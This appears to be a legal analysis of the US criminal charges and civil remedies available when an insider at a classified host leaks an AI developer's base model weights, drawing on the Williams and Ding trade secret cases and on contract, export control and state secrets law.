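A host insider who leaks a developer's unclassified base weights would most likely be charged with trade secret theft. The maximum is ten years in prison per count, the same as under section 793 of the Espionage Act, and prosecutors don't have to show that the weights relate to national defense or that the government keeps them secret. They must show that the developer took reasonable care to keep the weights secret and that the leaker intended someone to benefit economically. That intent is easier to prove against someone who sells the weights than against someone who publishes them on principle. Export control law allows sentences of up to 20 years, but whether it applies depends largely on who receives the weights.

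| Law | Main difficulty in a case about base weights | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Proving that the leaker intended an economic benefit | 10 years |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Proving that the leaker intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | 15 years |
| Disclosure by a federal employee (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Contractors' staff fall outside it | 1 year |
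| Theft of government property (18 U.S.C. 641) | The developer owns the weights | 10 years, or 1 year if the value is $1,000 or less |
| Computer misuse (18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2)) | Administrators often have permission to open the files | 1 year, or 5 years in more serious cases |
| Export control (Export Control Reform Act) | Many recipients need no licence | 20 years |
| Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793), for comparison | The government may not closely hold the information | 10 years |

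### What the Economic Espionage Act covers

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996 to protect companies' secrets. For trade secret theft under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the information was a trade secret;
2. the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without authorisation;
3. the defendant intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner;
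4. the defendant intended or knew that this would injure an owner;
5. the secret related to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce.

The commerce requirement used to be a serious obstacle. In 2012 an appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs' trading software, because the bank used the software internally and never meant to sell it. Congress widened the wording later that year. Developers of closed models don't usually sell their weights, but the current wording covers them because the developers sell a service that runs on the weights. The requirement also seems to be met when a developer sells only to governments. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) against Peter Williams, a defence contractor's executive, described hacking tools made for the US government and its allies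 as part of a product placed in commerce.

Section 1831, on economic espionage, does not require proof of the elements about economic benefit, injury and commerce. Prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or a body that it substantially controls. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). An individual convicted under section 1832 can be fined up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

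An insider who posts weights online for anyone to use would have a real defence under section 1832, which requires intent to provide an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. Somebody who wanted to break a company's monopoly or expose a military programme could say that they never aimed for others to profit. Prosecutors could answer that everyone who downloads the file gets something the developer charges for, and that the benefit doesn't have to go to the leaker. But they would still have to prove that the insider intended the benefit, because knowledge is enough only for the injury to the owner. A jury might not believe the insider, but this is a better argument than the same person would have under section 793.

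Since 2016 the Act has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An administrator could rely on this protection to show an inspector general how an agency was using a model. It doesn't cover giving the weights to a journalist or posting them on a public website.

Both offences include attempts. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), an appeals court held that prosecutors who charge only an attempt don't have to prove that the information was really a trade secret. The FBI could therefore use an undercover buyer to catch an insider before any weights left the building, and prosecutors wouldn't need to show the defence the real file.

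### Do weights stay a trade secret on someone else's machines?

Information is a trade secret under the Act only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. A leading closed model's weights clearly have that value, but weights that anyone can download don't, so copying them from a Secret network is not trade secret theft, though it may be another crime.

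The measures are harder to assess because the developer doesn't run the machines. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of the Google engineer Linwei Ding shows the kind of evidence prosecutors rely on. Google had guards, cameras and badge-controlled floors, and it monitored transfers out of its network. It limited the most sensitive files to staff who needed them for their work, made employees sign confidentiality agreements and trained them to protect its secrets. Classified networks have equivalents of almost all these measures, and their rules on rooms and removable drives are usually stricter than a company's.

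However, the Act requires the owner to have taken measures to protect the secret, and a developer can't discipline the host's administrators and may not be able to see their access logs. It is sensible to treat choosing a secure host and binding it to secrecy as a measure by the owner, since companies have always had to share secrets with suppliers and licensees. The secrecy obligation matters because owners lose their property right in a trade secret if they disclose it to people with no obligation to keep it confidential, as the US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that companies had submitted to the government.

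A written confidentiality agreement isn't always necessary. In *United States v. Lange* (2002), an appeals court found an aircraft brake parts maker's precautions reasonable even though its outside suppliers hadn't signed one, partly because the company split the work so that no supplier had the full plans. A developer can't split up weights this way, because the host needs all of them to run the model. The developer could encrypt the stored files and keep the keys from most of the host's staff, but it should also have a contract that forbids copying and covers every subcontractor with access.

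Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, officials presume that non-commercial software delivered without restrictive markings came with unlimited rights, which would let the government pass it on freely. Commercial software normally comes under the company's own licence, so this presumption should not affect an off-the-shelf model. But a version built to order for one agency might not count as commercial, and a missing marking could then give a leaker's lawyer a useful argument.

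Courts don't apply the reasonable-measures standard very consistently. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the 2025 decisions on it as mixed, and noted that judges had repeatedly rejected vague descriptions of what was secret. Weights are easier to describe precisely, because a checksum identifies the stolen file exactly. A jury would probably find that a developer took reasonable measures if it had a confidentiality clause and used an accredited classified host, but might not if the developer learned that hundreds of people could copy the file and did nothing.

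Merging an adapter into the weights shouldn't change this. The agency may own what its data contributed, but anyone who steals the merged file still gets nearly everything the developer paid to create. Anyone with a licence in a trade secret also counts as an owner under the Act, so prosecutors could argue that the leak injured the agency as well as the developer.

### Peter Williams and the hacking tools

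Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds unknown flaws in common software and builds tools to exploit them. He was Australian and had worked for his country's electronic intelligence agency. He stole eight components of these tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertised to the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

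Williams had access to the air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet, where Trenchant kept its code. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, which draws on the court papers, describes how he copied the code to a portable drive in the Washington and Sydney offices, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. He signed his contracts as "John Taylor". The first was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, and later ones included extra payments if the tools kept working.

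In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. In June 2025 he sold another tool for $500,000, days before he met the FBI. He told the agents that the thief had most likely copied the code from the secure network onto an external device. When they confronted him with evidence in August, he admitted that he had copied it that way himself.

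Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts under section 1832, each with a ten-year maximum, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He admitted causing a loss of $35 million. Prosecutors asked for nine years, and in February 2026 the judge sentenced him to seven years and three months. A later order for $10 million brought the restitution he owes to $11.3 million.

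At sentencing, Williams's lawyer made two arguments that bear on leaked weights. Zero Day reports that the lawyer called the tools "commercial products" rather than classified ones, and said there was no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell them to any government. In an Espionage Act case, the first argument might have persuaded a jury that the government did not closely hold the information. The second could have defeated an economic espionage charge. Neither was a defence under section 1832, so the arguments could only reduce the sentence. The judge said that stealing such software from a company that supplies intelligence agencies "necessarily implicates national security".

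The sentence was close to the nine years that Harold Martin received under the Espionage Act for hoarding National Security Agency files. The government was also able to protect sensitive evidence, because the judge closed the part of the hearing that dealt with harm to the company and to the intelligence agencies. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury sanctioned the broker under a law against foreign beneficiaries of trade secret theft, which had not been used before.

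The case is a good model for a prosecution over base weights because it involved private software, government customers, an isolated network and a trusted person with a drive. But Trenchant both owned the software and ran the network, so nobody had to decide whose security measures counted. Williams also pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the argument that the tools were trade secrets.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

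Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and his job gave him access to the designs he later took. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

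Meanwhile a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that it needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, when Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the earlier files. Google found them weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. A colleague had been scanning his badge in California so that he appeared to be at the office.

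In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all the espionage convictions in August. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had ruled earlier that section 1831 doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that one would benefit. In the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were connected to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023, months after most of the uploads had ended, he hoped to "make money off the Chinese government".

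Ding received one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

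The ruling makes section 1831 a risky charge against a host insider who sells weights to a private Chinese lab, unless there is evidence of what the insider believed, when they stole the weights, about the Chinese government's role. The charge would be much easier to prove if the buyer worked for an intelligence service. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022 for economic espionage and related offences. An appeals court could still restore Ding's espionage convictions if the US government challenges the ruling.

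Both cases ended in convictions under Section 1832, but Williams's sentence was more than seven times as long as Ding's. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology developed for the US government, received a sentence between theirs, 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for theft largely to the loss, which judges can estimate from the cost of developing the stolen information. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the guidelines could recommend the maximum sentence for stealing its weights. But the guidelines are advisory, and the statute sets no minimum.

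### The law for federal employees

Section 1905 of Title 18 makes it a crime for an officer or employee of the United States to disclose, without legal authority, a company's trade secrets that they learned through their official work. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the leaker meant to profit, so the law would cover a civil servant who published a developer's weights on principle.

But it covers only federal officers and employees, plus a few special groups such as private-sector staff on formal exchange placements with an agency. Engineers at Amazon or Palantir are neither federal officers nor employees, and the same is true of the contractor's staff who run Venado. A prosecutor might argue that contractor staff should count as federal employees because they do the government's work. But the federal pesticide law expressly treats contractors' staff as federal employees for its own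 ban on disclosing trade secrets, which suggests that Congress says so when it wants to include them.

The maximum sentence is one year, and a convicted employee must also lose the job. Prosecutors rarely use the section. In one of the few published appeals, *United States v. Wallington* (1989), the court upheld a customs official's conviction but read the section as requiring knowledge that the information was confidential. People who use a classified network would normally know this from its labels and their training. Military prosecutors have a simpler option for soldiers, since a court-martial can impose up to two years for disobeying a general order, including one on network use.

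### Government property and computer misuse

Section 641 punishes anyone who steals, or without authority sells or conveys, a record or "thing of value" of the United States. The maximum sentence is ten years if the value exceeds $1,000 and one year if it doesn't. The statute plainly covers a physical drive that belongs to an agency, but a portable drive may cost only a couple of hundred dollars. To reach the ten-year maximum, prosecutors would then need to count the value of the weights.

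The weights may not be a thing of value "of the United States", because the agency has only a licence to them. However, the section also covers property made under a government contract, which could include a version built to order. Courts also disagree about whether copying information is theft under this section. In *United States v. Girard* (1979), the appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of a former drug enforcement agent who had tried to sell the names of informants. The appeals court in California has been reluctant to apply the section to intangible information, and in 2022 the New York court held that advance news of a Medicare decision was not government property. Weights fit the section better than a planned regulation does because they have a market value, but a prosecutor with a good trade secret case has little reason to argue the point.

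The computer misuse statute, section 1030, punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. It looked like a strong charge against insiders until *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Under this ruling, people exceed their access when they obtain files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

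So an administrator who may open the weights folder as part of the job doesn't break this law by copying it for a buyer. The Court left open whether a written rule is enough to put a folder off limits or a technical barrier is needed. Since 2022, the Department of Justice's policy has generally required a technical barrier for charges. An administrator who has to borrow a colleague's password or grant themselves new permissions is much more exposed to prosecution under this law, as Joshua Schulte was when he restored his revoked access at the CIA. Deliberately deleting logs to hide the copying could be a separate offence under the same section, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

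Encrypting the weights and giving the key to only a few people would therefore help with prosecution as well as security. Anyone else who obtained the key and opened the file would have crossed a technical barrier. The basic offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the motive was financial gain, the information was worth more than $5,000, or the access furthered another crime.

### Export control

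In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that named model weights as a controlled technology. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from certain allied countries. Weights that anyone could download were exempt. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement alone didn't repeal the rule, but a prosecutor would be unwise to build a case on it after the department had publicly abandoned it.

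The general export rules still apply to unpublished American technology and software that the Commerce Department's control list doesn't name. Most such items can go to most countries without a licence, but a licence is required to send them to embargoed countries, certain military and intelligence users, or organisations on the department's Entity List, which has included the Chinese AI developer Zhipu since January 2025. An administrator who sent base weights to Zhipu without a licence would break these rules, but one who sent the same file to a start-up in Paris probably wouldn't.

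Willfully breaking these rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum prison term is twice that of section 793 and longer than that for economic espionage, and prosecutors don't have to prove that a foreign government benefited. They do generally have to prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. That could be difficult if the defendant was a storage technician with no export control training and the agency's warnings didn't cover the subject.

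The Export Control Reform Act applies to any person who violates the export rules or causes a violation, so it would probably cover a thief who sent the weights abroad. This matters because a thief may not count as an exporter. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* quotes the regulations' definition, which refers to a person with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. The developer or the agency might have that authority, but a thief does not.

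Separate export rules for military technology, which also carry up to 20 years in prison, could cover a model that an agency had fine-tuned to run part of a weapon system. Ordinary base weights are harder to bring under these rules. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers and found that each could produce information likely to count as controlled military data. If a foreign user gets that information from a model, the developer may have exported it. No regulation settles whether handing over the weights exports everything the model could write.

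The government can also issue an order about a particular model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its export powers to direct the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The directive, since lifted, was addressed to Anthropic and covered access to a service, so it would not obviously have bound a soldier or a laboratory administrator with a copy of the weights. If an order required a licence for the weights themselves, and the host passed it on to its staff, a later leak would be much easier to prosecute.

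Publishing the weights could be harder to prosecute as an export offence than sending them to one listed company. The export rules exclude technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further, and they don't clearly require the owner to have consented to publication. Prosecutors could argue that the upload was an export before the file became public. If a court rejected that argument, a public leak, which is the most damaging kind, would escape the heaviest of these penalties.

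## What can the developer recover through contracts and civil suits?

A developer whose base weights leak from a classified network would probably recover only a small fraction of its loss. It has a strong claim against the leaker, who won't be able to pay. The company that hosted the weights may have the money, but its contract is likely to limit what it owes. The US government could pay in full, but Congress has allowed few kinds of suit against it, and a leak by a rogue insider doesn't fit them well.

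| Leaker | Whom the developer can sue, and on what ground | What it can ask for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier or civil servant | The leaker, for trade secret misappropriation | Damages, an injunction, seizure of the stolen copy | The leaker can't pay |
| | The United States, for breach of contract, negligence or a taking | Money | Government immunity |
| Host's employee | The leaker, as above | As above | The leaker can't pay |
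| | The host, for breach of its contract or secrecy terms | Damages | A cap on liability |
| Subcontractor's administrator | The leaker, as above | As above | The leaker can't pay |
| | The subcontractor, under a secrecy agreement, or the host, if it answers for its subcontractors | Damages | No contract with the subcontractor |

### What the leaker owes

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. It uses the same definition of a trade secret as the criminal law, so the developer again has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Under the Act, people misappropriate a secret if they acquire it by improper means, or if they disclose it without consent despite a duty to keep it confidential. An administrator who was entitled to open the weights folder is therefore still liable for uploading the weights.

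Unlike prosecutors, the developer doesn't have to prove that the leaker wanted anyone to profit, so someone who published the weights on principle could be acquitted of trade secret theft and still lose the civil case.

The court can award the developer's actual loss plus any gain to the leaker not already counted in that loss, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the leak or, with reasonable diligence, should have. A developer that can't see the host's access logs has a good reason for not noticing sooner.

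In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officers to seize the stolen copy before the leaker knows about the suit. The developer has to show, among other things, that the leaker has the copy, would hide or destroy it if warned, and would evade an ordinary injunction. The court then keeps the drive offline and normally holds a hearing within seven days. Seizure could work well against an administrator with one drive in a desk at home. It does nothing about copies on strangers' computers, and if the drive also holds Secret files, the FBI will want to take the drive first.

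Anyone who acquires the weights with reason to know they were stolen is also liable, and a company that builds a product on them is likely to have far more money to pay damages than the leaker. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers and used Motorola's source code, and in 2020 a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million. The courts later reduced the total, but in 2024 an appeals court held that the Act covered Hytera's sales abroad because Hytera had also marketed the radios in the United States.

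Courts disagree on how to measure damages. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the appeals court in New York threw out a $285 million award for development costs the defendant saved, because the owner still had its secret and had shown no loss beyond its lost profits. If a developer's weights reached only one rival, that rival could make the same argument. If the weights are on the open internet, the argument fails because the secret has lost most of its value, but there may be nobody wealthy to sue.

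### If the leaker is a soldier or civil servant

Federal employees are immune from most state-law suits over what they do as part of their jobs, and the United States replaces them as defendant. A leaker would rarely qualify for this immunity, because selling a company's weights isn't part of anyone's job. The developer will still want to sue the United States, because the government can pay a judgment.

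Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has clearly consented. The Defend Trade Secrets Act contains no such consent, and it excludes "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity". That exclusion might protect an agency that had a legal basis for giving the weights to another contractor, but it wouldn't protect a leaker who acted unlawfully and without the agency's approval.

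In the Federal Tort Claims Act, the United States consents to be sued for its employees' wrongful acts where state law would make a private employer liable, but only if the employees were acting within the scope of their employment. A theft for personal reasons usually falls outside that scope. The developer could instead argue that supervisors were at fault for letting hundreds of people open the folder. The government would reply that the Act excludes claims based on discretionary decisions, such as how to balance security against access. That defense is weaker if the supervisors ignored a specific, mandatory rule.

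In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), an appeals court let a drug maker proceed under this Act after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's manufacturing secrets on a website. The court reasoned that officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets. But the staff who posted the secrets were doing their jobs, so the case is more useful to a developer whose weights an agency carelessly disclosed than to one whose weights an insider stole.

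A contract claim does not depend on whether the leaker was acting within the scope of their job. If the agency promised that the weights would stay secret, the leak itself may be a breach. If it promised only reasonable care, the developer has to prove that security was poor. The developer first submits its claim to the agency's contracting officer and can then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

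This claim can fail for two reasons unrelated to security. First, a developer that supplied its model through Amazon or Palantir may have no contract with the government, in which case it would generally need the intermediary to bring the claim on its behalf. Second, the official who signed the secrecy agreement may not have had authority to bind the government. In *Liberty Ammunition v. United States* (2016), an ammunition company lost its contract claim because the Army officer who signed its nondisclosure agreement lacked that authority.

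The last possibility is a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Disclosing a company's data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while a statute guaranteed its confidentiality. Companies that submitted data after Congress changed the law knew the risk and had no claim. The ruling would help a developer if an agency broke an explicit promise of confidentiality by giving the developer's weights to a rival. It would help much less if a rogue insider leaked them, because courts generally treat only authorised government acts as takings.

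### If the leaker works for the hosting company

An employer usually isn't liable for an employee who steals for personal reasons, so the developer's claim against the host depends mainly on what the host promised. If the developer delivered the weights under its own agreement with the host, it can sue for breach. If the agency received the weights and passed them to a contractor to host, the developer may have no contract with that contractor. Defence procurement rules can fill this gap, but they work best for noncommercial software.

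The rules rely on restrictive legends, standard notices that name a file's owner and state what the government may do with it. A company that forgets the legend has six months to ask permission to add one, and it must accept that the government isn't liable for anything disclosed in the meantime. A company can also add its own warning to other firms. The law firm Pillsbury reports that an appeals court allowed such warnings on noncommercial technical data in *Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force*, as long as they don't restrict the government's rights.

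The Pentagon replaced these rules on 1 February 2026. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* normally requires an outside company to sign the use and nondisclosure agreement in section 227.7103-7 before an agency gives it someone else's restricted software. The agreement makes the software's owner a third-party beneficiary, meaning the owner can enforce it without having signed it. The owner can sue the recipient directly, as well as anyone to whom the recipient disclosed the software.

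A contractor doesn't have to sign this agreement if its contract contains a standard clause on restricted information that the government supplies. The older version of that clause, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025), also lets the owner sue the contractor and requires the contractor to bind its employees to secrecy before they get access. Contracts that already include this version, numbered 252.227-7025, generally keep it, while new contracts use 252.227-7994. The 2026 rules accept the new version in place of the signed agreement, so it probably preserves the owner's right to sue, but a developer should confirm this in the host's contract. The numbers may change again, because formal rulemaking will follow these interim changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026).

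Commercial software largely falls outside this arrangement, because under the 2026 rules only the developer's licence governs the government's rights in it. The 2025 clause has a paragraph on commercial technical data but no matching one on commercial software. A developer that relied on its ordinary licence might therefore have no direct claim against a contractor that received the weights from the agency. The old clause does cover software under a specially negotiated licence with the right legend, so negotiating one might solve this.

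Closed weights may not even be commercial software. The definition covers software that has been, or soon will be, available to the public for sale, lease or licence, and software that would need only minor changes from such software. The public can buy access to a closed model but not its weights. The rules also define a computer program as instructions or rules that can cause a computer to perform an operation. Weights might meet that definition, or they might count as data that another program reads. An officer would probably treat a well-known chatbot's model as commercial software, but a sensible contract would state how the parties categorize the weights.

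### If the leaker is a subcontractor's administrator

A host might hire a smaller firm to replace disks or run backups. The developer probably has no contract with that firm and may not know its name. If one of the firm's administrators steals the weights, the developer can sue the administrator for misappropriation, but suing the firm is harder because it isn't automatically responsible for the theft.

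The Pentagon's nondisclosure agreement helps the developer if it applies. The recipient generally needs the owner's written permission to disclose restricted-rights software to others. If the government has wider rights in the software, the recipient must first have its subcontractors sign a consistent agreement. A subcontractor that has signed has little ground to object when the owner sues, but one that hasn't will argue that it isn't bound by a contract between others. The host will have breached its own obligations by giving an unsigned subcontractor access, so the developer may have a better claim against the host.

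For a commercial model, what the developer can recover depends on the licence and the hosting agreement. The most useful term would make the host liable for the actions of everyone it gives access to, including subcontractors. The developer would then need to sue only the host, which is likely to have more money than a small maintenance firm.

### Who owns fine-tuned weights, and who can sue over them

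If an agency's own staff fine-tune a licensed model, the licence decides who owns the result. If the agency pays a contractor to do it and the product isn't commercial software, the contractor keeps ownership under the Pentagon's standard terms. The government gets a licence whose breadth depends on who paid:

| Who paid for development | What the Pentagon may do with the software |
|---|---|
| The company alone | Use it within tight limits, with few disclosures to outsiders |
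| Both | Use it freely inside the government and disclose it for government purposes, normally for five years, then without limit |
| The government alone | Use it and disclose it to anyone, for any purpose |

This gives developers another reason to keep an adapter in its own file. The Pentagon decides who paid for each part of the software, down to the smallest part that can practicably be separated. The government would therefore get unlimited rights in an adapter it financed, while its rights in the developer's base weights would stay restricted. If engineers merge the two, an official could treat the merged file as one jointly funded product, and after five years the agency could lawfully give it to a competitor. The developer would argue that its base weights existed before the contract and can still be separated mathematically, but settling this in the contract would be safer.

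Civilian agencies are moving towards owning more of the AI work they pay for. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them, in memorandum M-25-22, to settle ownership and intellectual property rights in their AI contracts, but it exempted national security systems. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, proposed a contract clause that would give the government ownership of custom developments, probably including fine-tuned weights.

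Since licensees also count as owners under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer and the agency could both sue over the same stolen file. If the government owns the fine-tuned version, the developer should sue over the base weights inside it. The developer can prove they are there by comparing the stolen file with its own copy. The government would decide whether to sue over the rest. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction under the Act without suing for damages.

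### Copyright in weights

Copyright would make a leak easier to contain, because the developer could enforce it even against people who copied the weights without knowing they were stolen. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable. One reason is that weights may be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect functional procedures. Copyright also requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights' values. Developers could reply that their engineers made creative choices about the data and the training, but those choices affect any particular weight only indirectly.

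Copyright would make a practical difference within hours of a public leak. A copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a website, which then has a strong legal incentive to remove the file. Meta sent such notices after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. A developer that doubts its copyright has to rely on the website's cooperation or get a court order while people keep downloading the file.

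Henderson and Lemley also warn that federal copyright law may override state-law claims, including contract claims, against copying material that copyright doesn't protect. This is a serious problem for the terms attached to models that anyone can download. It matters less for a leak from a classified network, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act is a federal law and courts generally treat breaking a promise of secrecy as different from copying. But the developer can enforce a contract only against people who agreed to it, which excludes strangers who download leaked weights.

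### The secrecy agreement that insiders sign

Everyone with access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the United States. Signers agree to give the government any money they earn by disclosing classified information without authorisation. An insider who sold Secret fine-tuned weights would therefore owe the payment to the government, not the developer. If the insider gave the weights away, there would be no payment to claim.

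The form covers classified information, including some information still awaiting a classification decision. It doesn't cover base weights that nobody has classified or is considering classifying, even if they are stored on a Secret network.

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court awarded the government all of former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book about the fall of Saigon. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. Snepp lost because he had signed a broader agreement not to publish anything about the CIA without its approval, and he published the book without submitting it for review. An agency could write a similar agreement for people who handle a developer's weights, but the developer could enforce it only if the agreement named the developer as a beneficiary.

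### When the government's secrets stop the suit

Even a developer with a good claim may be unable to prove it. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a civil case to protect national security. The head of the department concerned must formally invoke the privilege, and the judge must agree that there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If the privilege applies, the developer can't get the evidence, however badly it needs it.

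The closest precedent for a company's secrets is *Crater Corporation v. Lucent Technologies* (Schall, 2005). Crater's inventors designed a coupler that could join fibre-optic cables underwater. According to *Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish* (Isaacs and Farley, 2009), the inventors shared unpublished drawings with Lucent, which was working on a classified Navy contract, and Lucent later offered them only $100,000 for a licence. In 1998 Crater sued for patent infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract.

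The Navy claimed the privilege over all information about the manufacture or use of any such coupler by or for the government, and eventually withheld about 26,000 documents. The trial judge dismissed the trade secret and contract claims because Crater couldn't show what Lucent had built for the Navy, and Lucent couldn't defend itself by ruling anything out.

The appeals court upheld the privilege but reversed the dismissal. It told the trial judge to determine exactly what trade secrets Crater had and whether there was a contract before deciding whether the case needed the secret evidence. Judge Newman, dissenting in part, would have ordered a closed trial, and pointed out that the secrecy order might prevent Crater from describing its own secrets.

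Crater still lost. On remand in December 2007, the judge found too little evidence that Lucent had used the coupler beyond research prototypes, and found that Lucent had never agreed to keep the technology confidential. Schulz (2008), in *Trade Secret Claims Against Lucent Ousted—Again*, reported that two contract claims survived that ruling. But the Federal Circuit rejected Crater's final appeal in *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies, Inc.* (2009), affirming the judgment without an opinion almost eleven years after the suit began.

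An AI developer would start in a better position. It can identify its secret with a checksum, and if the weights appear on a public website, it can prove the leak without knowing how the military used the model. It would have more trouble proving who took them. The best evidence would be the classified network's access logs, which the government might refuse to release. A host might also say that it had followed the agency's classified security instructions. If the privilege prevented the host from proving this, the judge could dismiss the claim because it would be unfair to make the host defend itself without that evidence.

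Suing the government itself carries the same risk, as *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows. The Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft contract, blamed the two companies building the plane, and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had withheld knowledge they needed. According to FindLaw, a trial court at one point awarded them $1.2 billion, but they lost on appeal because state secrets made their defence impossible to litigate. The US Supreme Court held that when secrecy blocks a plausible defence, judges should leave both sides where they were when the suit began. The companies therefore kept the money the Navy had demanded but couldn't collect the $1.2 billion.

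If a court applied the same approach to leaked weights, the developer would bear the loss, because the leak would have harmed it before it sued. But the Supreme Court suggested that companies could negotiate in advance what happens if secrecy prevents a court from deciding a dispute. A developer could ask for private arbitration by people with clearances, or for a fixed payment if the weights leak from the agency's network. Isaacs and Farley want courts to use closed proceedings and similar safeguards before dismissing such cases, partly because dismissal can deny owners compensation for property the government has taken. Their argument is persuasive for weights, since the largest developers already employ people with clearances, but judges don't have to follow it.

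### How much of the loss anyone could pay

Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion a month, and a leak lets competitors take a quarter of that for a year. The loss is

0.25 × 12 × $1 billion = $3 billion

An administrator who takes home $110,000 a year could pay very little of this. Federal law generally limits creditors to a quarter of take-home pay, or $27,500 a year here, so repaying $3 billion would take about 109,000 years. Bankruptcy often doesn't cancel debts for deliberate and malicious harm, so the leaker could owe the money for life.

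| Source of payment | Amount | Share of a $3 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of the leaker's garnished wages | $825,000 | 0.03% |
| Restitution on the scale that Peter Williams owes for stealing hacking tools | $11.3 million | 0.4% |
| A host that caps its liability at a year's fees of $30 million | $30 million | 1% |
| A host that caps its liability at a $200 million contract's full value | $200 million | 7% |

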